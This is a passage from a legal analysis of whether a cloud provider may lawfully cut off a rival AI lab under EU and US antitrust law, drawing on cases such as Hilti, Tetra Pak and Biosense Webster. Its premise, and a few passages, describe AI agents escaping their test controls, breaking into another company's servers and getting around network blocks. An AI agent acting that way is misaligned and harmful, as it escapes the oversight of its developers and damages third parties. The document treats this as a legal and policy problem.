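The same lower court extended this reasoning to public health in *Tetra Pak II* (1994). Tetra Pak had about 90% of the market for machines and cartons that package long-life milk and juice. Its contracts barred customers from using other companies' cartons on its machines. Tetra Pak argued that a badly made carton could cause serious problems for vulnerable people, and that it therefore had to control the whole packaging process.

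The court thought Tetra Pak could have told its customers what specifications a safe carton had to meet and, if some risk remained, used national health laws. Tetra Pak had itself pointed out that its contracts in the United States contained no such restriction and that legislation protected health there. It was arguing that the restriction did little harm to competition, but the comparison also suggests that the restriction was unnecessary. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 1996.

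A cloud provider can avoid Tetra Pak's failure by publishing the controls that a customer must have before testing agents on its machines, and by applying them to every lab, including its own. If Northgate did this, it would be enforcing a known standard when it suspended Calder, and Calder would know what to fix.

Neither judgment rules out safety as a reason altogether. The Commission's 2009 guidance, now withdrawn, accepted that excluding a product could be necessary for health or safety reasons related to it, though it repeated that public authorities normally set and enforce the standards. To succeed, Northgate would have to show that the cutoff could reduce the danger, that no milder step would have worked about as well, and that the harm to competition was not out of proportion to the danger.

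### Engineers, dentists and the Sherman Act

American courts are just as unsympathetic when competitors agree on a restriction and call it a safety measure. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that low bids would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

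The trial court never investigated whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Courts judge most agreements between firms under the "rule of reason", which covers only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. A defendant cannot justify an agreement on other grounds, however reasonable. Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for quality and safety as well as price, and an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one. The Court observed that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act.

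The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to health care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted the X-rays to help decide whether a treatment was worth paying for. The dentists argued that insurers would misjudge cases from X-rays alone and patients would get worse care. The Court found this argument no better than the engineers'. It also found that the evidence didn't support the argument, because the dentists could not point to any patient who had been harmed.

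The dentists also claimed that Indiana's policy forbade what the insurers were doing. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the illegality of a practice does not by itself justify an agreement between competitors to stop it. Competitors carrying out a state's policy are immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises them.

Both decisions would cause serious trouble for Northgate in variation (c), where three providers agree to refuse Calder. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) expects the engineers' case to be a problem even for labs that agree to pause their own training, but sees little antitrust risk if each lab decides for itself.

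### One firm acting alone

In the basic case Northgate decided alone, so Calder would have to sue under Section 2. Calder could argue that the reasoning in the engineers' case also applies to a monopolist. The Court objected that the society had imposed its own view of the costs and benefits of competition on the whole market, and a monopolist can do the same alone.

However, the same opinion says that an individual seller might reasonably refuse to discuss a price until it understands the job, and that such decisions are not open to antitrust attack. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), saying that a single firm's conduct is unlawful "only when it threatens actual monopolization". The Federal Trade Commission's *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct* says courts give much weight to whether the firm had a legitimate business justification.

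The Supreme Court has not decided whether one firm's safety concern can be such a justification. The answer probably depends on the concern. If Northgate cuts off the customer because it thinks the world would be safer with fewer frontier labs, it is objecting to competition itself, as the engineers did. If it does so because the customer's agents have broken into someone's servers, it is objecting to the customer's conduct, and would have the same objection to a customer in any other industry.

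Lower courts generally expect a monopolist to justify its conduct as a form of competition, such as offering a better or cheaper product. Improving security can qualify. In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), the appeals court accepted that Apple's restrictions on apps made iPhones more secure and private, which customers value and which sets Apple apart from its rivals. Northgate could make a similar argument for removing intruders from its cloud. That argument would be harder to make for protecting third parties from Calder's unfinished model, since Northgate's customers are not paying for that protection.

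Under *Qualcomm* and *Novell*, Northgate's sincere fear of a disaster would probably be enough to justify the cutoff, even if it has nothing to do with making a better product. Courts that follow *Viamedia* might still weigh that fear against the harm to competition. The rest of the argument therefore matters most in the EU.

### Protecting its own systems, obeying an order or protecting the public

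A provider's justification is strongest when it cuts off a developer to protect its own systems and the customers who share them. The danger then comes from the provider's own service, and no authority is better placed to deal with it in the first hours. *Android Auto* accepts this justification, and most suspension clauses cover it.

A legal order is stronger still, because the provider has no choice. The Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that EU competition rules do not apply to conduct that national law requires, if the law leaves the firm no room to compete. They do apply if the law only encourages or permits the conduct. US federal law works similarly, at least if Congress has made the duty binding. Felstead argues that a statute requiring labs to stop at specified danger levels would remove most of the antitrust problem with a joint pause.

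Informal encouragement from officials isn't enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices said federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. If an official telephones Northgate to say somebody ought to stop Calder, Northgate should ask for a written order, find out which law authorises it, and do no more than the order requires. For example, an order to stop offering a model to the public would not justify deleting its checkpoints.

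The remaining case is a provider that acts on its own judgement to protect the public, as Hilti said it was doing. Northgate has a better case than Hilti did, because Calder's agents have already harmed another company by breaking into it from Northgate's machines. *Hilti* would still count against Northgate if it stopped the run because the finished model might help someone build a weapon.

### Does *Hilti* apply to AI?

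The best argument that Hilti does not settle Northgate's case rests on the judgment's wording. The court noted that Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and then said that "in those circumstances" dealing with such products was not Hilti's job. Northgate can argue that the circumstances are different when no authority can stop a training run in time. Builders had been using the rival nails for years, so Hilti could easily have written to the British authorities and waited for a reply, whereas agents can get into another company's servers in an afternoon.

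Northgate can sometimes act before an authority has looked at the evidence, but urgency justifies only the steps that cannot wait until then. For example, it can suspend the run at two o'clock and send the logs to the authorities at three. The speed of the agents does not justify ending the contract a month later without telling anyone in government.

A harder problem for Calder is that there may be no authority with the power to stop the run. Calder could reply that legislators have considered the dangers of AI and chosen not to ban the training of powerful models. The Court of First Instance also treated the nail makers' competition as legitimate as long as the authorities had not ruled against them. Northgate would say that a gap in the law doesn't mean legislators have judged the activity safe, especially when the technology changes faster than legislatures do. This is Northgate's best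 reply to *Hilti*, but no EU court has ruled on it.

Northgate next argues that a dangerous model threatens people who never agreed to use it. The engineers' society also said it was defending public safety, and people who cross a bridge did not choose its engineer either. The potential harm from AI is on a different scale. Felstead thinks there may be merit in the argument that AI's risks are different in kind because they are catastrophic and diffuse and fall largely on outsiders, so a court might be more lenient towards pauses triggered by tests and monitored afterwards.

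But the scale of the danger also makes the decision easy to abuse. Suppose the cutoff costs Calder €500 million and the disaster Northgate fears would cost €10 trillion. If the cutoff has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, its expected benefit is €1 billion, twice its cost. At 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is €100 million, a fifth of its cost. Nobody can estimate the chance accurately enough to tell these two cases apart. Northgate has an incentive to choose the higher estimate because the cutoff would weaken a rival, which is a good reason for someone else to make the estimate.

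Finally, Northgate might argue that it had to act because it could be liable for the harm. Hilti made this argument too, and the Court of First Instance rejected it because EU competition law would lose its force if each firm's own reading of liability law took precedence. A cloud provider that knows its machines are being used in a break-in does face a real legal risk if it lets the break-in continue, but stopping it removes most of that risk. Liability for what strangers might do with a finished model is much more speculative, and Northgate could reduce it by having Calder agree to cover such claims, much as OpenAI did for CoreWeave.

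Together, these arguments give Northgate a good case for a temporary suspension but a weak one for deciding on its own that nobody should finish Calder's model.

### Who can order a model or a training run to stop

The European Commission, through its AI Office, is responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and has had the power to do so since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

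These powers fit Northgate's situation badly. They apply to developers, so the Commission would use them against Calder and not its cloud provider. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model also assumes that it is already on the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before that point, although under the Commission's guidelines the duty to manage systemic risk begins with the main training run. The Commission might therefore ask Calder to pause a run to reduce the risk, but no provision expressly lets it stop one, and Calder could challenge the request.

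The United States has no federal statute written to stop a dangerous model. The closest substitute is export control. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or lets foreigners use it, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. These controls can take effect very quickly, as Anthropic found in June 2026. But they restrict foreign access, so they are a poor way to stop an American lab from training a model at home. They matter more if the customer is foreign. In May 2025 the department warned that cloud providers may need a licence if they know a customer is training a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

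Sanctions restrict the provider more directly. If the US Treasury puts a lab on its main sanctions list, American companies must generally stop dealing with it. The EU can also forbid companies to make resources available to people or firms on its lists. However, the US emergency powers behind most sanctions require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Those powers were designed for hostile governments, terrorists and their suppliers, not for a domestic lab with poor test controls.

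Congress is considering more direct powers. A bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

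A draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers would allow much less. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the government would also have to prove the risk to a court before blocking a model.

Any of these bills would make it harder for Northgate to argue that no authority could act, and would give it somewhere to take its evidence. Under a law like Anthropic's, the two companies would probably argue about dangers that are serious but not imminent. Calder would say that Congress had decided to let such models go ahead. Northgate would reply that Congress had limited what the government may do and left private suppliers free to choose their customers. American law favours Northgate's answer, but in the EU a similar limit would help Calder,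 because *Hilti* leaves the decision to public authorities.

### How an official finding changes the case

Suppose Northgate reports Calder to the authorities on the afternoon of the suspension. It would not always need a special power to do so. California's frontier AI law, for example, provides a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The authorities' response could matter more than Northgate's beliefs.

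If a competent authority orders Northgate to stop the run, Northgate has a nearly complete defence while the order lasts. Calder's dispute is then mainly with the government, over whether the order is valid and how much it covers.

An order addressed only to Calder helps Northgate less. If the Commission required Calder to keep its model off the EU market, Northgate could refuse to run that model for European users, because Calder's competition with that model would no longer be legitimate in the *Hilti* sense. But Northgate would need another reason to stop Calder from training a corrected version or serving other models.

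An authority might also publish a finding that the model is dangerous but not order any action. That finding would be good evidence that the danger was real, and Northgate could no longer be accused of relying only on its own judgment of a rival. Northgate would still have to show that a cutoff was proportionate, particularly if the authority had recommended something milder.

The worst result for Northgate is that an authority examines the evidence and decides the run can continue. Northgate would then be repeating an allegation that officials had rejected, as the Court of First Instance imagined Hilti doing. It might still protect its own network, since a regulator could be satisfied with the model without having checked whether Calder's agents can reach Northgate's control systems. But it would have almost no chance of justifying a termination on public safety grounds.

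An answer will often take weeks. The lack of one doesn't prove that the run is safe, but it doesn't authorise Northgate to keep it suspended indefinitely either. Northgate should set a date to review the suspension and restart the run if Calder has fixed the problem by then.

### A warning, throttling, a suspension or termination

Northgate has several possible responses, and a court would compare the one it chose with the others. Throttling means restricting the service without stopping it, for example by blocking outside connections or reducing the number of chips. The table is based on the assumption that Calder has four weeks of training left, and on the earlier estimates of how long Calder would need to move to another cloud.

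| Response | Effect on the danger | Delay to Calder's model | When it is likely to be proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | None until Calder acts | None | Calder's test controls are weak, but no agent has escaped |
| Blocking outside connections | Contains most agents, though some may find a way around the block | Little or none | An agent has escaped by a known route |
| Halving the number of chips | Slows training, but does not contain agents | About four weeks | Rarely |
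| Suspending everything for a week | Stops all activity on the cluster during an investigation | About a week | Agents have escaped and nobody knows how far they got |
| Termination | Removes the danger from Northgate's machines, but perhaps only moves it to another cloud | About three months, or five if Calder loses its checkpoints | Calder refuses to make repairs, or its agents escape again afterwards |

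Blocking outside connections could be less disruptive than cutting off service, because a training run needs fast connections inside the cluster but can usually manage without the internet. However, the block might fail. Northgate could cite the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026, despite new controls, to argue that a network block was not a reliable substitute for a cutoff on the first day.

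Stopping the training as well as the tests is fairly easy to justify if Calder was testing early versions of the same model, since further training could make the next agents better at escaping. It is hard to justify if the agents used an older, finished model, because stopping the training would then delay Calder's next product without affecting the agents.

Termination is hard to defend as a way to protect the public. If Calder can finish the model on another cloud three months later, termination only delays the model and may move it to a provider that monitors its customers less carefully. The delay might be useful if Calder or a regulator uses it to improve safeguards. However, termination fully protects Northgate's own systems, and it may be proportionate for that purpose if Calder has shown that it can't or won't control its agents.

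The same distinction helps decide what should happen to Calder's checkpoints. If the problem is Calder's test environment, Northgate has no safety reason to keep them. If the problem is the model itself, handing over the checkpoints lets Calder continue elsewhere. Northgate might want to hold them while an authority decides, but it would then control a competitor's most valuable asset because of its own opinion of the danger. To justify keeping them for more than a few days, Northgate would need to refer the matter to the authorities very quickly and preferably get a court order.

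## Pretext: testing whether safety was the real reason

A pretext is a stated reason that was not the real one. Hilti lost without any finding that it was insincere, because protecting the public from dangerous nails was not its job. Calder would instead accuse Northgate of cutting it off for some reason other than the escaped agents. The accusation can succeed even if everything Northgate says about the agents is true. For example, if Northgate would only have warned a bank customer after the same incident, but suspended Calder because Calder is a rival, its safety reason is a pretext.

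### The order of proof in US courts

Section 2 cases usually follow an order that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out in its 2001 decision against Microsoft. The plaintiff first proves monopoly power and conduct that harms competition. The defendant then offers a justification and some evidence for it. The plaintiff can reply that the justification is a pretext or, if that fails, that the harm outweighs the benefit.

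The order is less favourable to a plaintiff who complains that a monopolist stopped dealing with a rival. The leading decision now comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and neighbouring states, which issued it on October 5, 2026. Align Technology makes Invisalign, the market-leading clear braces, and a scanner that measures patients' mouths for them. In 2015, Align agreed to make Invisalign work with the scanners of a Danish competitor, 3Shape (Werden, *Clarifying Antitrust Law by Straightening Teeth*, 2024). Align later ended the arrangement, and dental practices sued.

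Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal*, reads the decision as requiring the plaintiff to show that the termination had no reasonable, non-pretextual business justification. Courts should not ordinarily then weigh the justification against the harm to competition. The Ninth Circuit reversed a judgment in Align's favour and decided that a jury should judge whether Align's reason was a pretext.

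If courts don't weigh harm against benefit, pretext is often the plaintiff's only answer to a plausible justification. Calder would have to show that safety was not the real reason for the cutoff, or perhaps that the cutoff was too poorly suited to the danger for safety to be a reasonable justification. Showing that the cutoff harmed Calder more than it protected others would not be enough.

The decision also helps Calder. Herbert Hovenkamp reports that the court approved of distinguishing primary from secondary refusals to deal, citing Erik Hovenkamp's *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*. Northgate's cutoff would be a secondary refusal.

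### Kodak's patents

After the Supreme Court let the repair firms' case against Kodak go to trial, Kodak argued that its patents and copyrights entitled it to withhold spare parts. In *Image Technical Services v. Kodak* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury should presume this justification is valid, but that the plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving pretext. The trial judge had not told the jury about the presumption, but the appeals court thought this made no difference because the jury would probably have found pretext anyway. Only 65 of the thousands of parts in Kodak's machines were patented, and Kodak refused to sell the others too. Its parts manager testified that patents "did not cross [his] mind" when the policy began.

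A company can therefore lose by relying on a good reason that nobody had thought of at the time. Northgate's lawyers might later find a stronger argument than the escaped agents, such as the risk that Calder's model could help somebody build a weapon. Using that argument could hurt Northgate's case more than help it if nobody raised it on the afternoon of the suspension.

Other courts give motive little or no weight. In 2000 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, declined to follow *Image Technical* and refused to examine why Xerox would not sell its patented parts. In *Olympia Equipment*, Judge Posner dismissed evidence that Western Union staff had called their competitors "turkeys", because hostility to a rival is irrelevant if the conduct is not objectively anticompetitive. A court may also never reach the question of motive. *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization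 Claims* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that the startup AliveCor lost a case in January 2026 about access to heart rate data on the Apple Watch because Apple had no duty to deal with AliveCor.

A court that ignored motive would have trouble telling a safety cutoff from an exclusionary one, because the two can look identical from outside. Posner's criticism of intent evidence still has merit, since almost every company wants to beat its competitors and a rule based on angry emails mainly punishes people who write carelessly.

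### Innovative Health v. Biosense Webster

A recent jury trial shows what can happen when the other side can test a safety justification. Biosense Webster, a Johnson & Johnson company, makes the CARTO 3, a machine that maps a patient's heart. Biosense's specialists operate it for hospitals for free. The machine uses catheters, which Biosense sells new and Innovative Health cleans and resells used at about half the price.

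In April 2016 Biosense adopted a national policy of withholding its specialists from hospitals that used other companies' catheters. Hospitals had been buying about a quarter of the catheters for Biosense's CARTO 3 machine from those companies. Only about 5% of the hospitals ran the machine with their own staff, so most could not use it without Biosense's help.

Biosense gave two reasons for the policy. It said that Innovative was free riding on support that Biosense paid for, and that the policy ensured the catheters were safe. The trial judge, James Selna, ruled for Biosense on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *Innovative Health, LLC v. Biosense Webster, Inc.* (2024). It found that Biosense had offered no data showing that Innovative's catheters were unsafe, only tests of a different company's catheters. Hospitals complained about reprocessed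 catheters at about the same rate as they did about Biosense's own. Biosense had also not proved that free riding justified higher prices. It could still try to prove both reasons at trial.

In May 2025 the jury found for Innovative on every claim: unlawful tying under federal and California law, monopolisation and attempted monopolisation. It awarded the full $147.4 million Innovative had asked for, which the law automatically tripled to $442.2 million.

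The jury made no separate finding on Biosense's reasons. A firm accused of tying can win if the benefits of its policy outweigh the harm, so the jurors may have thought the safety concern was false, or real but too weak to outweigh the harm. The evidence is clearer in the Central District of California's order in *Innovative Health LLC v. Biosense Webster, Inc* (2025), in which Selna banned the policy. Biosense had supported all users before it adopted the policy. An expert testified that other makers of mapping machines gave free support even when a hospital used another company's catheters. Biosense did not dispute that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Innovative's catheters as substantially equivalent to its own.

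Biosense's internal documents were more damaging. One read, "If we control supply, we can greatly minimize competitive activity." AMDR's *Analysis and Select Evidence and Testimony* (2025) quotes an email in which an executive wanted to cut off another reprocessor's supply "and crush them", followed by a villain's laugh. AMDR is the reprocessors' trade association and abridged its quotations, but Selna's order quotes similar documents. These messages were about collecting used catheters to keep them from competitors, not about withdrawing support, but they still gave the jury a reason to doubt that patients were Biosense's main concern.

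Selna refused to overturn the verdict in August 2025, as Koenig (2025) reported in *J&J Unit Can't Shake $442M Loss In Catheter Antitrust Suit*. Biosense appealed the damages and the injunction, and no ruling is publicly known. According to a brief for Innovative by Antitrust Law Professors (2026), Biosense disputes the finding that its customers were locked in. Biosense could therefore win the appeal without the court reconsidering the company's reasons.

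Logs showing what Calder's own agents did would put Northgate in a much stronger position than Biosense. Reports about another lab's agents would be weaker evidence, like the tests of another company's catheters.

Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, has also cited patient safety to defend its restrictions on refurbished instruments. It has argued that refurbishers lacked FDA clearance they needed, an argument Biosense could not make about Innovative. But the main dispute has been about market definition. In January 2025, a judge ended one trial before the jury decided, ruling that the repair company that sued had not met the lock-in conditions from *Kodak*. The FTC supported the company's appeal, and the Ninth Circuit revived the case in August 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Revives $140M Robo-Surgery Antitrust Case*. A jury has yet to decide whether Intuitive's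 safety reason is genuine.

### Anthropic's cutoffs of Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

The best-known cutoffs between AI companies involved finished models, and the supplier gave commercial reasons. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

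Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had another incentive, because its coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Windsurf. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes this as perhaps the more important fact.

Anthropic's two explanations are consistent with each other. A company short of chips has to limit supply to some customers, and might well start with one that its main rival is about to own. Later events support the explanation about OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought most of the company. By January 2026, Windsurf's default model was based on Claude. If Anthropic had wanted to remove Claude Code's competitors, it would have had little reason to supply Windsurf again. Critics could reply that the cutoff had already driven away some of Windsurf's users.

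In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic told *Wired* that it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which is milder than a complete ban. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. According to Brookings, xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model.

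Anthropic could cite its written terms, which, as Brookings quotes them, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service". That could cover a coding or legal app as well as a rival model. Google forbids using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule for its models' output. A published rule makes it harder to argue that a company invented its reason afterwards. But Anthropic's rule is openly about competition, so a monopolist that relied on one like it would be admitting the motive a plaintiff needs to prove.

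In the United States, Anthropic could probably admit with little antitrust risk that it no longer wants to serve a rival. Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, estimated Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models at 40% in 2025, which is too low for monopoly power. Brookings also notes that a developer that loses one model can switch to others. A cloud provider with a small market share could do the same as Anthropic. Northgate has more to lose from giving an excuse that turns out to be false than from admitting that it no longer wants to serve a rival. The exception is its contract with Calder, which allows a suspension for security but not for rivalry.

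### Proposals for non-discrimination rules

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to prohibit model providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers, including their own products. Their draft law would also stop a provider from favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, and require it to publish its policies on denying service. They say Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under such a rule. Brookings supports the idea but doubts that Congress will act soon.

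The draft covers model providers but not companies that rent out chips, though Congress could extend it to them. If it did, Northgate would argue that a lab whose agents have escaped is not similar to one whose agents haven't. Northgate would also need an exception for security. The draft's security clause is faulty. Read literally, it means that the law does not require providers to respond to security incidents, when it was presumably meant to say that the law does not stop them from responding.

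Even a well-drafted exception would leave courts to decide whether a provider was really responding to an incident. The duty to publish policies might be more useful, since courts could compare the provider's decision with those policies. The case against a wider rule is that a provider might tolerate a dangerous customer for longer if cutting it off meant a lawsuit about discrimination.

### What evidence would decide Calder's case

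Northgate has too little market power for most of Calder's antitrust claims. A jury is more likely to hear about Northgate's motives in a claim like Subspace's, for interference with Calder's business, where an improper purpose can be enough. The same evidence of motive would matter in either kind of case.

| Evidence | Suggests safety | Suggests pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Northgate acts within hours of finding the escaped agents | It waits three weeks, then acts just before Calder's launch |
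| Internal documents | Security staff discuss the agents and how to contain them | Executives discuss Calder's lead in models |
| Its own models | Northgate stopped its own work after a similar escape | It carried on |
| Written criteria | It had published the rule and applied it to other customers | It wrote the rule for Calder |
| Outside assessment | It gives an independent assessor the logs and accepts the result | It refuses, or ignores a favourable result |
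| Milder steps | It tried them, or recorded why they would not work | It never considered them |
| Freed capacity | The chips stay idle or go to an unrelated customer | Its own model team takes them at once |

These facts are not equally useful, because a provider looking for an excuse would do some of the same things as a worried one. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Northgate was sincere. A worried provider might suspend Calder on the day of the escape 90% of the time, and one looking for an excuse might do so 80% of the time. Learning that Northgate acted that day would then raise the judge's estimate to only about 53%.

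Now suppose that Northgate's own agents had escaped in the spring and it had let them keep running. Perhaps 10% of providers truly worried about safety would have done that, compared with 60% of those using safety as a pretext. The chance that safety was a pretext would then rise from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Calder should put more effort into investigating how Northgate treated its own agents than how quickly it acted.

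In variation (b), Northgate continues a comparable training run of its own. How much this weakens its safety justification depends on the reason it gave for cutting Calder off. If it said that models of this size are too dangerous to train, its own run contradicts that reason. If it said that Calder's agents had escaped, Calder has to find a similar failure at Northgate or show that Northgate tests its agents under equally weak controls.

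In variation (d), Calder had given notice that it was leaving, so a prompt suspension could be a response to the notice or to the agents. A court would learn more from how Northgate treated other customers that left, and customers that had security problems but stayed, than from the timing.

Calder would ask for internal messages from everyone who took part in the decision. Northgate can reduce the risk that these contain evidence of a competitive motive by having its security staff decide without the model team. A message from the model team celebrating the cutoff the next morning would then be weak evidence of why Northgate acted. Northgate must also keep relevant messages once it expects a lawsuit. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google failed to preserve internal chats, and the judge told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

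METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a possible model for an outside assessment. The assessor would need access to Calder's confidential work, so the two companies would probably have to choose the assessor together. Northgate should agree in advance to restart the run if the assessor is satisfied, so that it can't cite a bad result but ignore a good one.

**The freed capacity.** The FTC found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve a big AI developer partner, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. A shortage may be a real reason to move chips from one customer to another, but it is not a safety reason, and Northgate should not call it one. Meta cited capacity as a reason for excluding rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and the Italian authority still ordered it to let them stay while it investigated.

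### When both motives are real

Northgate's motives would probably be mixed. Its head of security might be frightened while the head of its model team is delighted.

In the American litigation against Align, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, saw evidence both that Align wanted to harm a competitor and that it had a valid business reason. He ruled for Align without a trial in 2024, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Northern District Of California Grants Summary Judgment*. The Ninth Circuit reversed him because the parties still disputed Align's true reason. According to Herbert Hovenkamp, however, the court did not say that a bad motive cancels a good one. The court in *Image Technical* treated evidence that the stated reason had played no part in the decision as evidence of pretext, which also suggests that a bad motive alone isn't enough. If a jury believes that the escaped agents were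 one of Northgate's real reasons, Northgate will probably win on the antitrust claim.

Under a stricter test, a court would ask whether Northgate would have done the same to a customer that was not a competitor. American courts use a version of this test in some employment cases, when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for firing someone. The test would work well for a cloud company because the court could look at how the company treated its other customers. Antitrust courts have not generally adopted it.

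Motives can also change. Northgate might suspend the run on Monday because nobody knows where the agents are. On Thursday its engineers report that the agents are gone, and on Friday its executives decide to end the contract and give the chips to the model team. The fear that led to the suspension doesn't explain the decision to end the contract. Northgate should record a new reason each time it extends the suspension or makes it more severe, and name the people who decided.

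Mixed motives matter less in the EU. The Court of Justice held in *Tomra* (2012) that an authority does not have to prove that a dominant firm intended to harm competition, though it may take intent into account. If Northgate were dominant, a sincere fear about safety would not excuse a termination that went further than necessary. The model team's delight would not make a necessary one-day suspension unlawful, but it would give the Commission a reason to check whether Northgate had needed the second day.

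## Several suppliers refusing together

A cutoff by Northgate delays Calder's model, but stops it only if every other cloud provider also refuses Calder. Suppose five companies could host the run, and each has a 70% chance of refusing after reviewing the evidence independently. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The real chance may be higher because all five companies could be alarmed by the same logs.

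Providers that want to stop the run therefore have a reason to agree with each other. In variation (c), Northgate and two other large providers promise not to serve Calder. Competition lawyers call this a concerted refusal or group boycott. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 TFEU apply to the promise, and neither requires Calder to prove that any of the three is a monopolist or dominant. A customer that loses one supplier can usually turn to that supplier's competitors, but an agreement among the suppliers removes this protection.

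The damages are also harsher. Under US law, each member of an unlawful agreement is liable for three times the victim's whole loss, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a member that pays cannot make the others contribute. If the boycott cost Calder $500 million, Calder could collect the entire $1.5 billion from Northgate.

### When a US court condemns a boycott without a full inquiry

The rule of reason usually requires a long and expensive study of the market. But American courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, "per se", on proof of the agreement alone. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), the Supreme Court treated a group boycott this way even though the victim was a single appliance shop.

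*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the per se rule against group boycotts. Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that paid its members rebates from its profits. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice, a hearing or a stated reason. Pacific said they were punishing it for selling wholesale as well as retail, while Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. An appeals court held the expulsion illegal per se because Pacific had not received a hearing.

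The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said the boycotts that courts had condemned per se were generally attempts to put competitors at a disadvantage, by refusing them something they needed or getting suppliers or customers to refuse it. These boycotts often had three features, though the Court did not insist on all of them:

- the boycott cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed in order to compete;
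- the boycotting firms had a dominant position in their market;
- no plausible argument showed that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive.

Pacific could still buy from Northwest as a non-member, and it had not shown that Northwest had market power or controlled anything essential. Courts therefore had to judge Pacific's claim under the rule of reason.

Variation (c) is closer to the old pattern than Pacific's expulsion was, because Northgate builds models that compete with Calder's and has persuaded Calder's other possible suppliers to refuse to supply Calder. If none of the three providers built models, no competitor of Calder's would have organized the refusal, and a court would be more likely to study the market before deciding.

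### Good motives and the trial lawyers

In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people in criminal cases, for $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. They thought these rates were too low to provide a decent defence. When the city did not raise them, the lawyers stopped taking new cases, and within two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court assumed that the lawyers' old rates had been unreasonably low and that poor defendants were now better represented, but it still condemned their boycott as illegal per se. It also held that a lack of market power was no defense. The Court compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even to a driver who endangers nobody.

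Northgate can argue that its agreement is more like Pacific's expulsion, where market power mattered, than the lawyers' case, because the lawyers were fixing their own pay. That argument might get it a full inquiry, but it wouldn't make public safety a defence, because the engineers' case ruled out such reasons even under the rule of reason. The providers would do better to argue that the refusal improves their cloud service by keeping intruders off their networks.

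The Court also distinguished an earlier case in which the First Amendment protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, because those boycotters wanted equal treatment, whereas the lawyers wanted more money for themselves. A provider that builds no models could argue that it gains nothing from Calder's absence, but Northgate could not make that argument because it builds its own.

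### Agreement or parallel decisions

If three providers read the same report about Calder and each decides on its own to refuse Calder service, there is no agreement and Section 1 doesn't apply. But three separate refusals can look the same from outside as a secret boycott.

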